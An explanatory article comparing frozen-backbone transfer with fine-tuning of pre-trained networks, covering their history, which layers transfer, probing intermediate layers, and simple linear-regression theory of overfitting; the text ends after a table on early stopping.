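# Freezing or Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Network: Retained Generalisation and Fit to Target Data

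## Two ways to reuse a pre-trained network

Transfer learning means reusing a neural network trained on one task for another. It exists largely because labelled data is expensive. Training an image network from scratch can take a million labelled photographs, so a hospital with only a few hundred scans can instead adapt a network trained on a large general dataset. In *feature-based transfer*, the pre-trained layers are frozen and only a new part on top of them learns. In *fine-tuning*, the pre-trained layers keep learning too. Freezing tends to preserve the network's general abilities, and fine-tuning tends to fit the new task more closely, though in some cases one method does better on both.

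### Backbone and head

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of adjustable weights (the network's parameters), applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly (the weight's gradient), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

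A *pre-trained network* has already been trained on a large source dataset. For images, the usual source has been ImageNet, whose best-known version has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For text, the source is ordinary writing, and the network learns to predict missing or upcoming words, which requires no human labels.

The last layer of such a network is of little use for other tasks. An ImageNet network ends in 1,000 outputs, one per class, and none of them stands for a brain tumour. The earlier layers are easier to reuse. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses chairs as an example. Most ImageNet pictures have nothing to do with chairs, but a network trained on them learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, which also help with recognising chairs. Practitioners therefore replace the last layer with a new output layer, the *head*, and keep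 the rest as the *backbone*. The backbone turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, which the head turns into a prediction.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this compactly:

f(x) = v · g_B(x)

Here x is the input, B is the set of all the backbone's parameters, B₀ is their pre-trained values, g_B(x) is the feature vector and v is the head. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. With several classes, v is a table with one row of weights per class.

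The backbone is much larger than the head. In *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide to the Keras software library, Chollet (2020) adapts Xception, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, to tell cats from dogs. The backbone has 20,861,480 parameters and produces 2,048 features per image. The head has 2,049 parameters, one weight for each feature plus a constant.

### What each method trains

Let L be the error on the target training data and η the learning rate. Feature-based transfer repeats one update, with B fixed at B₀ throughout:

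v ← v − η ∂L/∂v

Full fine-tuning repeats two updates together, with B starting at B₀ and then moving away from it:

v ← v − η ∂L/∂v  
B ← B − η ∂L/∂B

Both methods minimise the same kind of error on the same data and differ only in which parameters they train. In the cats-and-dogs example, freezing leaves 2,049 parameters to train, while fine-tuning trains about 20.8 million, some ten thousand times as many.

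The recipe for feature-based transfer is short:

1. Load the pre-trained network and remove its output layer.
2. Mark every backbone parameter as non-trainable.
3. Add a new head with random starting weights.
4. Train the head on the target data.

Fine-tuning begins the same way and goes further:

1. Load the pre-trained network and swap its output layer for a new, random head.
2. Preferably, train this head alone until it stops improving.
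3. Make the backbone trainable.
4. Continue training everything at a much lower learning rate, and stop before accuracy on held-out examples starts to fall.

A small calculation explains the second step. Suppose the backbone is a single weight matrix B, so that g_B(x) = Bx, and the head is a vector v. The error on one example is (v·Bx − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient for B is 2(v·Bx − y) times the outer product of v and x. Because v is a factor in the gradient, the updates to B are random as long as v is random. They are also large, since the early predictions are bad. This is why Chollet calls it critical to train the head to convergence first. However, several of the best-known fine-tuned systems trained the head and backbone together from the start and relied on a small learning rate to protect the pre-trained weights.

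Batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain, also complicate freezing. They rescale their inputs using a running mean and variance. These statistics are not trained by gradients, and they can drift during fine-tuning unless the programmer keeps them fixed. Chollet warns that the drift can suddenly destroy what the network has learned.

The head can have one or more layers. With a single-layer head, the method is called a *linear probe*, the simplest form of feature-based transfer. A larger head can combine frozen features in ways a linear one cannot, and it can draw on several layers of the backbone at once. "Frozen" describes only the backbone, so a frozen system may still have millions of trainable parameters in its head.

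### What the choice costs

A frozen backbone always returns the same features for the same input, so they need to be computed only once. The practitioner stores them and trains the head on them. In Chollet's example, storing 2,048 features for each of the 9,305 training images takes roughly 76 megabytes, about the size of the network itself. Fine-tuning changes the features after every step, so stored features cannot be reused. Each pass over the data requires running the whole network forward and then computing gradients backward through every layer, while keeping each layer's intermediate results in memory.

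Vila-Cruz, Morán-Fernández and Bolón-Canedo (2026), in *Beyond Backbone Backpropagation*, used a laptop graphics card to compare the training times of fine-tuning and stored features, with 100,000 microscope images of tissue and an image network called DenseNet121. One training run took about 1 hour 46 minutes with fine-tuning and a little over 6 minutes with stored features. The features need computing only once, so the gap widens when a practitioner tries many training settings. For 160 settings, the totals were 281 hours with fine-tuning and 1.7 hours with stored features. The fine-tuning baseline updated only the last backbone layer and the head, so full fine-tuning would have taken even longer. Their own method first adjusts the backbone's normalisation layers to the new images, so it is not pure freezing. On the full dataset of roughly 328,000 images, DenseNet121 scored lower with stored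 features (80.7%) than with the fine-tuned last layer (84.2%).

Small image datasets are often augmented by randomly flipping, rotating or cropping each image on every pass through the data, so that the network's input varies. Stored features are computed only once, so they can't vary between passes, and this drawback matters most when data is scarce. Running the frozen backbone again on each pass restores augmentation and still avoids backpropagating through the backbone, but it gives up most of the speed gained by storing features.

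Sharing one frozen network across several tasks saves storage and computation. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) fine-tune a separate copy of BERT, Google's language network, for each task. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, so ten tasks require storing 1.1 billion, and a text that needs all ten answers has to go through ten networks. Ten linear heads on one frozen BERT would add 1,536 weights each for a two-way decision, and the text would go through BERT once. Partial methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, keep some of this saving.

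Freezing is not always simpler, because fixed features often need a more elaborate head to do well, and someone has to design that head for each task. The survey *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) gives this as the reason fine-tuning is usually more convenient for language work. A fine-tuned BERT needs one new output layer, and Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on a single Google accelerator chip. In *Audio ALBERT* (2020), a study of a speech network, fine-tuning raised accuracy most on hard tasks, such as recognising individual speech sounds, but it took longer to train and used more memory.

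### Two meanings of "generalisation"

People who say that freezing "keeps generalisation" may mean either of two things, and the evidence for them is different.

One form of retained generalisation is accuracy on the target task when the inputs change. *In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the target training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task when the inputs come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, or sketches instead of photographs. The two can differ widely. For example, Kumar and colleagues describe a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. It reaches 98% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images but 82% on STL, a different collection of similar objects.

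The other is the ability to do different tasks. A language network fine-tuned to sort legal documents may become worse at answering general questions. Researchers call this loss *forgetting*.

Freezing prevents forgetting because B stays at B₀, so the old head still fits the old features and the network keeps all its earlier abilities. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, but a saved copy of the original network preserves those abilities and takes up only disk space. Forgetting therefore matters mainly when one network must perform both the old and new tasks.

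Freezing the backbone does not guarantee good out-of-distribution accuracy. The features stay the same, but the new head learns only from in-distribution examples and may rely on features that happen to predict the answer only in that distribution. Only experiments can show whether a frozen backbone handles shifted inputs better than a fine-tuned one.

Both meanings differ from *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training examples, including their accidental features, and then does worse on new examples from the same source. The risk grows as the number of labels falls relative to the number of trainable parameters. It is greatest in *few-shot* learning, where an N-way K-shot problem has N classes with K labelled examples of each. A 5-way 1-shot problem has five labelled examples in total.

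### Where the two methods came from

The modern form of the choice dates from 2013, a year after a large convolutional network (a type of network suited to images) won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network of the same design on ImageNet, froze all its weights and used the outputs of its upper layers as general-purpose image features. On Caltech-101, a standard object-recognition test, a simple linear classifier on these features reached 86.9% with 30 training images per class. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, reached 84.3%. Part of the advantage came from pre-training on a million outside images, which the older systems did not use. Donahue and colleagues froze the weights because they expected a network of that size to overfit badly if trained on so little data.

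Within weeks, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) gave evidence for fine-tuning. The paper dealt with finding and labelling objects inside a picture, a task with few labelled examples at the time. With frozen ImageNet features, its system, R-CNN, scored 46.2 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, compared with 33.7 for a strong hand-engineered detector. Fine-tuning the network on the benchmark's own training images raised the score to 54.2. Fine-tuning started at a tenth of the original learning rate to avoid destroying the pre-trained weights.

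Frozen features became popular because they were easy to use. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) trained a linear classifier on 4,096 features from a publicly available network and beat specialised systems at tasks including recognising indoor scenes and flower species. Some of these results depended on augmenting the training images. The researchers expected that tuning the features to each task would raise the scores further.

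Language researchers faced the same choice in 2018. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that fine-tuning had failed on text because nobody knew how to do it, so networks overfitted small datasets and forgot what they had learned. With a more careful training schedule, a network fine-tuned on 100 labelled film reviews matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, used a frozen network instead. Their system, ELMo, fed the fixed outputs of a language network into a separate model for each task and improved results on all six tasks they tried. ELMo was often a hybrid, because in most cases they trained the language network a little further on unlabelled text from the target field before freezing it. Later that year Devlin and colleagues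 labelled the two strategies "feature-based" and "fine-tuning", and their success with BERT did much to make fine-tuning the default for text.

### The textbook rule

This work led to a rule of thumb that freezing suits few labels or a similar task, while fine-tuning suits many labels or a different task. The advice about labels is meant to avoid overfitting, a risk that *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) relates to the size of the target dataset and the number of transferred parameters. If the dataset is small and the parameters are many, fine-tuning may overfit, so practitioners often freeze them. The advice about similarity assumes that features learned for one task will already suit similar tasks but will need reworking for distant ones.

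The short version hides a difficulty, since the two conditions can point in opposite directions. A copy of notes for a Stanford course on image recognition, *Transfer Learning and Fine-tuning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), avoids this by treating the four combinations separately:

| | Task similar to the source | Task very different from the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Few labels** | Freeze; linear classifier on the top features | Freeze; linear classifier on features from an earlier layer |
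| **Many labels** | Fine-tune | Train from scratch, though starting from pre-trained weights often still helps |

In the Stanford notes, the number of labels determines whether to freeze, and similarity to the source mostly determines which layers to reuse. The course page *Transfer Learning* has a looser rule, which is to freeze when the target dataset is small *or* similar to the source. Under that rule, a practitioner with many labels and a similar task would freeze the network, whereas the Stanford notes recommend fine-tuning.

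Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared freezing with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Fine-tuning gained most over freezing when the target task closely resembled the pre-training task, and freezing did better when the two tasks differed greatly. This is probably because a network already close to the target needs only small adjustments, which fine-tuning supplies, but Peters and colleagues also suspected that the networks' architecture played a part.

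## Which layers carry over to a new task

The Stanford notes recommend taking features from an earlier layer when the new task is very different. That advice assumes a network's early layers are *general*, meaning useful for many tasks, and its late layers are *specific* to the task it was trained on. An image network's first layer learns much the same detectors for edges and blobs of colour from almost any photographs, while its last layer is tied to the classes it was trained to recognise. Features must change from general to specific somewhere in between, and in 2014 Yosinski and colleagues measured where.

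### Splitting ImageNet in half

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. The random split made the halves similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, so each half received six or seven on average. They trained one eight-layer convolutional network on A and another on B.

Next they chose a number n between 1 and 7, copied the first n layers of a trained network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the new network on B. For each n there were four variants:

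| | Copied layers frozen | Copied layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Layers copied from the A network** | AnB | AnB+ |
| **Layers copied from the B network** | BnB | BnB+ |

A3B, for instance, has three frozen layers from the A network and five new layers trained on B. If it does as well as a network trained on B from scratch, which reached 62.5% accuracy, then the third layer's features are general, at least between these two tasks. In the control, BnB, the copied layers come from a network that was also trained on B, so any loss of accuracy cannot come from features suited to the wrong classes.

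Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Freezing three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing four or more reduced it considerably. A steady shift from general to specific features does not fully explain this pattern, because the BnB control also lost accuracy when the network was split in the middle, most of all after layers 4 and 5. With six or seven layers copied, BnB's accuracy was nearly back to 62.5%, while AnB's was not. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that specific features caused most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 but less than half of it at layers 3 to 5.

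### Why freezing can hurt on an identical task

Yosinski et al. (2014) attribute the rest of the drop in accuracy at layers 3 to 5 to *co-adaptation*. Neighbouring layers change together during the original training and come to depend on each other's details. Freezing layer 4 and starting layer 5 from random weights breaks that fit, and layer 4 can no longer adjust to restore it.

The frozen features in BnB contain enough information for the task, since putting back the original upper layers would restore the original accuracy exactly. Gradient descent fails to find an equally good solution. When the copied layers could also learn (BnB+), the drop in accuracy disappeared. Near the top of the network, only one or two layers have to be relearned, and gradient descent does this well enough.

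So freezing can reduce accuracy even when the source and target tasks are identical. The loss depends on where the frozen layers end and what is trained above them. A linear probe on the last layer of features should lose little to co-adaptation. Freezing half a network and training several new layers on top is riskier. Freezing the lower layers and fine-tuning the upper ones from their pre-trained weights should mostly avoid the problem, since the two parts are still adapted to each other when training begins.

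Copying layers from A and then fine-tuning them gave the best results. These AnB+ networks beat training from scratch on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training does not explain the gain, because they also beat the BnB+ networks, which trained for just as long, by 1.4% and 1.7% respectively. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised that the effect persisted through 450,000 further training steps on a dataset large enough to train the network without severe overfitting.

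Li, Herranz and Jiang (2019) studied similar eight-layer networks in *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* and found that the advantage of fine-tuning over training from scratch shrinks as the number of target images grows. A gain of about 2% with 645,000 images is therefore probably near the low end of what pre-training can add.

The evidence is limited to one network design from 2012 and four random splits. Because each network took nine and a half days to train, there are few results for each value of n, so Yosinski and colleagues averaged the gains over several layers.

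### More distant tasks

To test dissimilar tasks, Yosinski and colleagues made a second split that separated 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural things. Frozen features became less useful with depth much faster than in the random split. With seven layers copied, accuracy was 25 points below the baseline, compared with 8 points before. This supports the notes' advice to use earlier layers for distant tasks.

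Even features from the distant half were better than untrained ones. When the frozen layers had random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third onward.

The pattern also appears in networks that solve differential equations. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, trained small networks with four hidden layers to calculate the electric potential around a charge, and moved the charge to create a family of related tasks. The first layer was general across positions and deeper layers were mostly more specific. Repeating the copy-and-freeze protocol gave consistent results. The ordering was less clear in very wide networks, where the second and third layers became more specific and the fourth somewhat less so.

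### Early layers are sometimes the ones to train

These results encouraged the practice of freezing the early layers and fine-tuning the late ones. But the two halves of ImageNet differ only in their classes, and both consist of ordinary, clear photographs. If the images change, for example because a camera adds noise, the edge detectors in the first layer may be the part that needs adjusting.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by training one contiguous block of layers and freezing everything else, including the layers above it. They first trained each network on a large source dataset and then adapted it with a small set of labelled target examples, such as 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images followed by 1,000 corrupted ones. Unlike Yosinski and colleagues, they kept all the trained weights as the starting point,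 so no layer had to relearn its job from scratch. They used ResNets, a common family of convolutional image networks, and compared three kinds of change:

| Dataset | What changes in the target data | Best part to train | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Images corrupted by noise, blur and so on | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Images corrupted | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
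| Living-17 | Same classes, different subtypes | Middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Same classes, different subtypes | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Every label swapped for another | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | A misleading cue no longer predicts the label | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | A misleading cue no longer predicts the label | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

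Training one part of the network matched or beat training all of it on all seven datasets, though the gap on Living-17 is within the margin of error. On CIFAR-C, the advantage appeared even with one labelled image per class and narrowed as the number of labels increased. Lee and colleagues therefore present freezing as a way to cope with scarce target data, and expect training more layers to work better when data is plentiful.

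Two real-world datasets gave similar results with a transformer (described in the next sub-section) pre-trained on images and their captions. On tissue scans from different hospitals, where lighting varies, training only the embedding layer, which comes first, reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite photographs from different regions, where the shape and spacing of buildings vary, training only the last three blocks did best, reaching 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. The gaps were smaller with a different training algorithm.

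A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is tuned. Let its output be v · φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the head and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, so the network receives Ax instead of x. Changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ exactly undoes the corruption, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only v may not help, because the corruption can move information into directions that B maps to zero, and no head can recover that information.

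Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by a number t. Replacing v with tv fits the new answers exactly, but changing only B may not. For instance, if all the weights in v are positive, the output can never be negative, so no B can fit the answers when t = −1.

Lee and colleagues also simulated localised damage by adding random noise to one part of a trained network, then retrained each part in turn. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was in later parts, full retraining did about as well as targeted retraining, so choosing the right layers made a large difference only for damage to the first block.

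In practice, it is hard to know which part of the network to train. Trying each block and checking it on held-out target data is reliable but takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues' Auto-RGN needs only one run. It gives a higher learning rate to weight tensors whose gradients are larger relative to their weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but usually did worse than training only the best block.

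In robot models too, the layers that need adapting depend on what has changed. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained one region of each network at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their size, as a rough indicator of how much adaptation the region needed. In all five networks, a changed visual appearance mostly affected the vision part, and reworded instructions mostly affected the language part.

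In tests on a real robot arm, they then used an estimate of this need to decide where to place LoRA weights. With reworded instructions, this selective method succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts and full fine-tuning in 22, although the selective method trained only 0.04% as many parameters. In five new scenes without further training, the selective method succeeded 11 to 23 times out of 30, while full fine-tuning succeeded 2 to 11 times. Every method trained for the same number of passes over a few dozen demonstrations, which may have disadvantaged full fine-tuning, since it could have needed to stop earlier.

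### Choosing layers to train in transformers

Most large language models and many recent image models are *transformers*, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention step combines information from different words or image patches, and a feedforward step then processes each word or patch separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector that passes from block to block.

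In such a network too, the best layers to train depend on what needs to change. Multilingual language models often give the right answer in the wrong language. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) decoded the intermediate layers into words and found that the last few layers mostly determine the language of the reply. Training only those layers, 3–5% of the parameters, raised the share of replies in the intended language from under 20% to more than 98%, nearly identical to the result of full fine-tuning, without reducing task accuracy. This resembles the last-layer cases in Lee and colleagues' experiments, because the network already produces the right answer and only the form of the output is wrong.

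Translation involves both unfamiliar input and unfamiliar output. *LLaMAX2* (2025), a study of translation training for language models, got its best results by training the bottom four and top fifteen layers together.

Freezing most of the network works less well on other tasks. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) reports on an image-generating transformer adapted to estimate depth, outline objects and edit pictures. On every task except editing, training only the last few blocks gave worse results than training more of the network. Freezing only the input embeddings gave the lowest depth error, but the whole transformer was updated for the final models. Training the late layers alone may not have been enough because the tasks require a new kind of output for every part of the image.

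In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose the broader rule of freezing the deep half of a network and training the shallow half. They continued training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on Chinese text. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question, the model trained this way scored 29.4%, compared with 26.6% after full training and 25.4% when the shallow half was frozen instead. All three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence for how to treat a competent model.

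### Reading features from the middle

When the backbone is frozen, the new head can take its input from any layer, though it usually uses the last one before the old output. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the pre-training task, which for many of these models is predicting the next word.

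Their image results were similar. Accuracy rose steadily to the last layer in four transformers that do not learn by predicting the next image patch, but peaked in the middle layers of a fifth that does. However, next-piece prediction cannot be the whole explanation. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, describes an image network trained to match pictures with captions, and that network's best general-purpose features also lie in intermediate layers.

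The distance between the pre-training data and the new task also matters. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on features from inside and at the end of each block in 15 image networks and 9 language models. Taking features from a different location improved accuracy only slightly on image datasets where the usual probe already did well, such as photographs of flowers, and more on harder ones. For one network, DINOv3, choosing the best location raised accuracy on hand-drawn doodles from 61% to 68%.

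They also trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. With heavier corruption, the best probe location was earlier in the network and outperformed the usual location by more. The gains were smaller for networks pre-trained on more data, probably because that data more often included images like the target ones. The networks also differed in design and training method, so the link to the amount of pre-training data is only suggestive.

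These are upper bounds, since Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location for each case using the test results. They also tried fixed rules that need no search. In language models, reading from a normalisation step 60% of the way up the network raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Reading the ordinary block output at the same depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Simply moving to the middle therefore gained much less than expected from Skean and colleagues' figures. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. Clustering compares feature vectors directly, whereas a trained probe can compensate for a poor layer by giving more weight to useful features.

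In image networks, the best fixed rule was to use the feedforward step's internal activations in the last block instead of the block's output. This improved accuracy in 64% of the 270 network-dataset combinations. On DINOv3, the average gain was only 0.4 points for the model size studied most closely, so the last layer remains a reasonable default for a strong image network and familiar images.

The advantage of intermediate layers also depends on the type of network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained probes on frozen networks using labelled examples from shifted data. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. When Uselis and Oh trained the probes only on in-distribution examples,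 intermediate layers still helped, with a gain of 20 points on CelebA, although they used some shifted examples to choose the layer.

Fine-tuning usually makes the choice of layer less important. Odonnat and colleagues probed an image network before and after fine-tuning it on data unlike its pre-training set. The middle layers gave the best features before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. Starting from a good intermediate layer can still help. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) reports that cutting networks that predict molecular properties off at their best intermediate layer, then fine-tuning the remaining layers, improved results by 8.5% on average over fine-tuning the full depth. It also left fewer parameters to train. About 71% of the combinations of network and task benefited.

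## Why few labels favour freezing, and why fine-tuning overfits less than its size suggests

In Chollet's cats-and-dogs example, fine-tuning adjusts about 20.8 million parameters using 9,305 images. Fine-tuning should overfit badly here by the textbook rule, which compares the number of parameters with the number of labels. Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly how much freezing helps when labels are scarce, and why fine-tuning still does much better than the rule suggests.

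### Misfit and estimation error

Some of a predictor's error on new examples comes from noise in the answers, such as mislabelled scans, and no method can remove it. The rest, the *excess error*, has two sources. *Misfit* is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, because no head can compute the right answer from the frozen features. *Estimation error* arises because n labels do not determine the best weights exactly.

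Freezing the backbone leaves some misfit to the target data but keeps estimation error low, because training fits only the head to the labels. Training every parameter can remove the misfit, but it means estimating many more parameters from the same labels. More labels reduce only the estimation error, so a frozen network's accuracy eventually levels off.

Suppose each input x consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the label is w*·x plus noise of variance σ². With such inputs, the excess squared error of any weight vector w is |w − w*|², its squared distance from the true weights. If a frozen backbone passes on only k of the d numbers, its misfit b² is the sum of the squared entries of w* for the numbers it drops.

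Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact average error of least squares in this setting. Subtracting the noise σ² from their formula gives the excess errors:

Linear probe on k features: b² + (σ² + b²) · k/(n − k − 1)  
All d weights trained from scratch: σ² · d/(n − d − 1)

The first formula requires at least k + 2 labels and the second at least d + 2. In the probe's formula, the first term is the misfit, b², and the second is estimation error. b² appears in both terms because the part of the answer that depends on the dropped numbers acts as extra noise when the probe is fitted.

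With k = 10, d = 100, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.2, the excess errors are:

| Labels n | Probe on 10 features | All 100 weights from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.31 | 5.26 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| 551 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The probe is better with fewer than 551 labels and worse with more. Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossing point for any values:

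n = d + 1 + (d − k) · σ²/b²

This explains both halves of the textbook rule. The crossing point rises with the noise and with the number of weights that freezing leaves untrained (d − k), so freezing stays better up to a larger n when the network is large or the labels are unreliable. It falls as the misfit grows. If the source task were closer to the target, so that b² was 0.02 instead of 0.2, the probe would stay ahead until n = 4,601.

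The errors in the right-hand column are higher than they need to be, because they come from plain least squares with no safeguard against overfitting. The average error is infinite when n is d − 1, d or d + 1, but a well-tuned penalty on large weights removes that peak. The column also describes training from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights.

### What the frozen-feature theory guarantees

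In the example, someone has already chosen the k features. In practice pre-training has to find them, and Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how much data this takes. In their basic setting, T source tasks each have n₁ labelled examples, and one k-dimensional linear representation of the d-dimensional input serves all of them. The learner finds the representation from the source tasks, freezes it and fits a new head with n₂ target labels. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

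σ² · (kd/(n₁T) + k/n₂)

compared with σ² · d/n₂ for learning the target task alone. The first term is the cost of finding the representation, and all n₁T source examples help to reduce it. The second is the cost of the head. With d = 100, k = 10, σ² = 1, 20 source tasks of 10,000 examples each and 200 target labels, the bound is about 0.055, against 0.5 without pre-training.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

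- The source and target tasks share exactly the same representation, so the misfit is zero once pre-training has found it.
- The heads of the source tasks, taken together, use all k features roughly evenly.
- The source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary.

Du and colleagues also give a version for one source dataset with many classes, which is closer to ImageNet. This version requires the classes to be diverse in the same way.

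*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extended this kind of result to classification and to deep networks. Its bound divides the error from learning the representation by a number ν that measures the diversity of the source tasks. Diversity matters because pre-training can learn a feature only from tasks that use it. If every source task depended on colour alone, good and bad shape features would give the same source accuracy, so a target task about shape could fail no matter how many source examples there were.

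This bound is more general but shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. It assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and that the network can express the true representation. Tripuraneni and colleagues list adapting the representation to the new task as an open direction, so neither result compares freezing with fine-tuning.

Real frozen features do not come with a known useful size k. Xception returns 2,048 features per image, far more than the number of labels in a few-shot problem, so a linear probe can overfit too. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculated how many features to keep when pre-training consists of finding the directions in which unlabelled data varies most (principal component analysis). The model has one especially strong direction of variation. If the target task is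 aligned with that direction, the best number depends on both kinds of data:

- With little unlabelled data, pre-training cannot identify the important directions, and it is best to keep nearly all of them.
- With much unlabelled data and few labels, it is best to keep very few.
- With many labels, there is little reason to discard anything.

The middle case is closest to current practice, and there the benefit of freezing depends on using few features as well as keeping them fixed. Njaradi and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints, by training linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, probes on networks with more pre-training did best when the features were compressed more strongly. With larger datasets, the probes did best with all or nearly all features.

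With only about 100 sentences, however, the best size was large again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to the sentiment signal lying mostly outside the directions of greatest variation. Discarding features creates misfit in this case, so having fewer labels does not always make it better to use fewer features.

### Why the starting point limits overfitting

Fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in its initial weights, but when labels are few this changes where training ends. In linear regression, the gradient of the error on one example is 2(w·x − y)x, a multiple of x, so every update adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. With n examples and d weights, where n is less than d, the training inputs span at most n of the d directions, and gradient descent never moves the weights in the remaining directions. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training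 data exactly, and gradient descent ends at the one nearest to its starting point. This is called *implicit regularisation* because it keeps the weights near the start without an explicit penalty.

Let w₀ be the pre-trained weights. Without noise, training closes the part of the gap w* − w₀ that lies in the span of the training inputs and leaves the rest untouched. A random set of n directions out of d captures on average a fraction n/d of the gap's squared length, so the expected excess error is

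(1 − n/d) · |w* − w₀|²

With d = 100 weights and n = 50 examples, fine-tuning ends with an error of 0.1 if the pre-trained weights are at squared distance 0.2 from the target weights. Training from zero ends with an error of 0.5 if the target weights have squared length 1.0. Both runs train the same weights on the same examples until the training error is zero, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the starting point.

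The number of weights matters much less. With the same squared distance of 0.2 but a million weights instead of 100, the error after training would still be no higher than 0.2, the error before any fine-tuning. In this model, fine-tuning a network with far more weights than labels lowers the error only slightly, but without noise it does not raise the error.

This changes when the labels are noisy. If training continues until the network fits every label exactly, Belkin and colleagues' formula adds σ² · n/(d − n − 1) to the error. With σ² = 1, that term is 1.02 in the example, and the fine-tuned network is much worse than the one it started from. The usual remedy is *early stopping*, which ends training before the network has fitted the noise.

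Its effect is easy to estimate if training moves in a straight line from w₀ to the final solution and stops after covering a fraction a of the way. The part of the gap that training can close shrinks to (1 − a)² of its size, while the noise contributes only a² of its full amount. Choosing the best a gives these excess errors, again with d = 100 and n = 50:

| Noise σ² | Pre-trained weights, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned until it fits every label | Fine-tuned, stopped at the best point | From scratch, fits every label |
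|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 1.52 |

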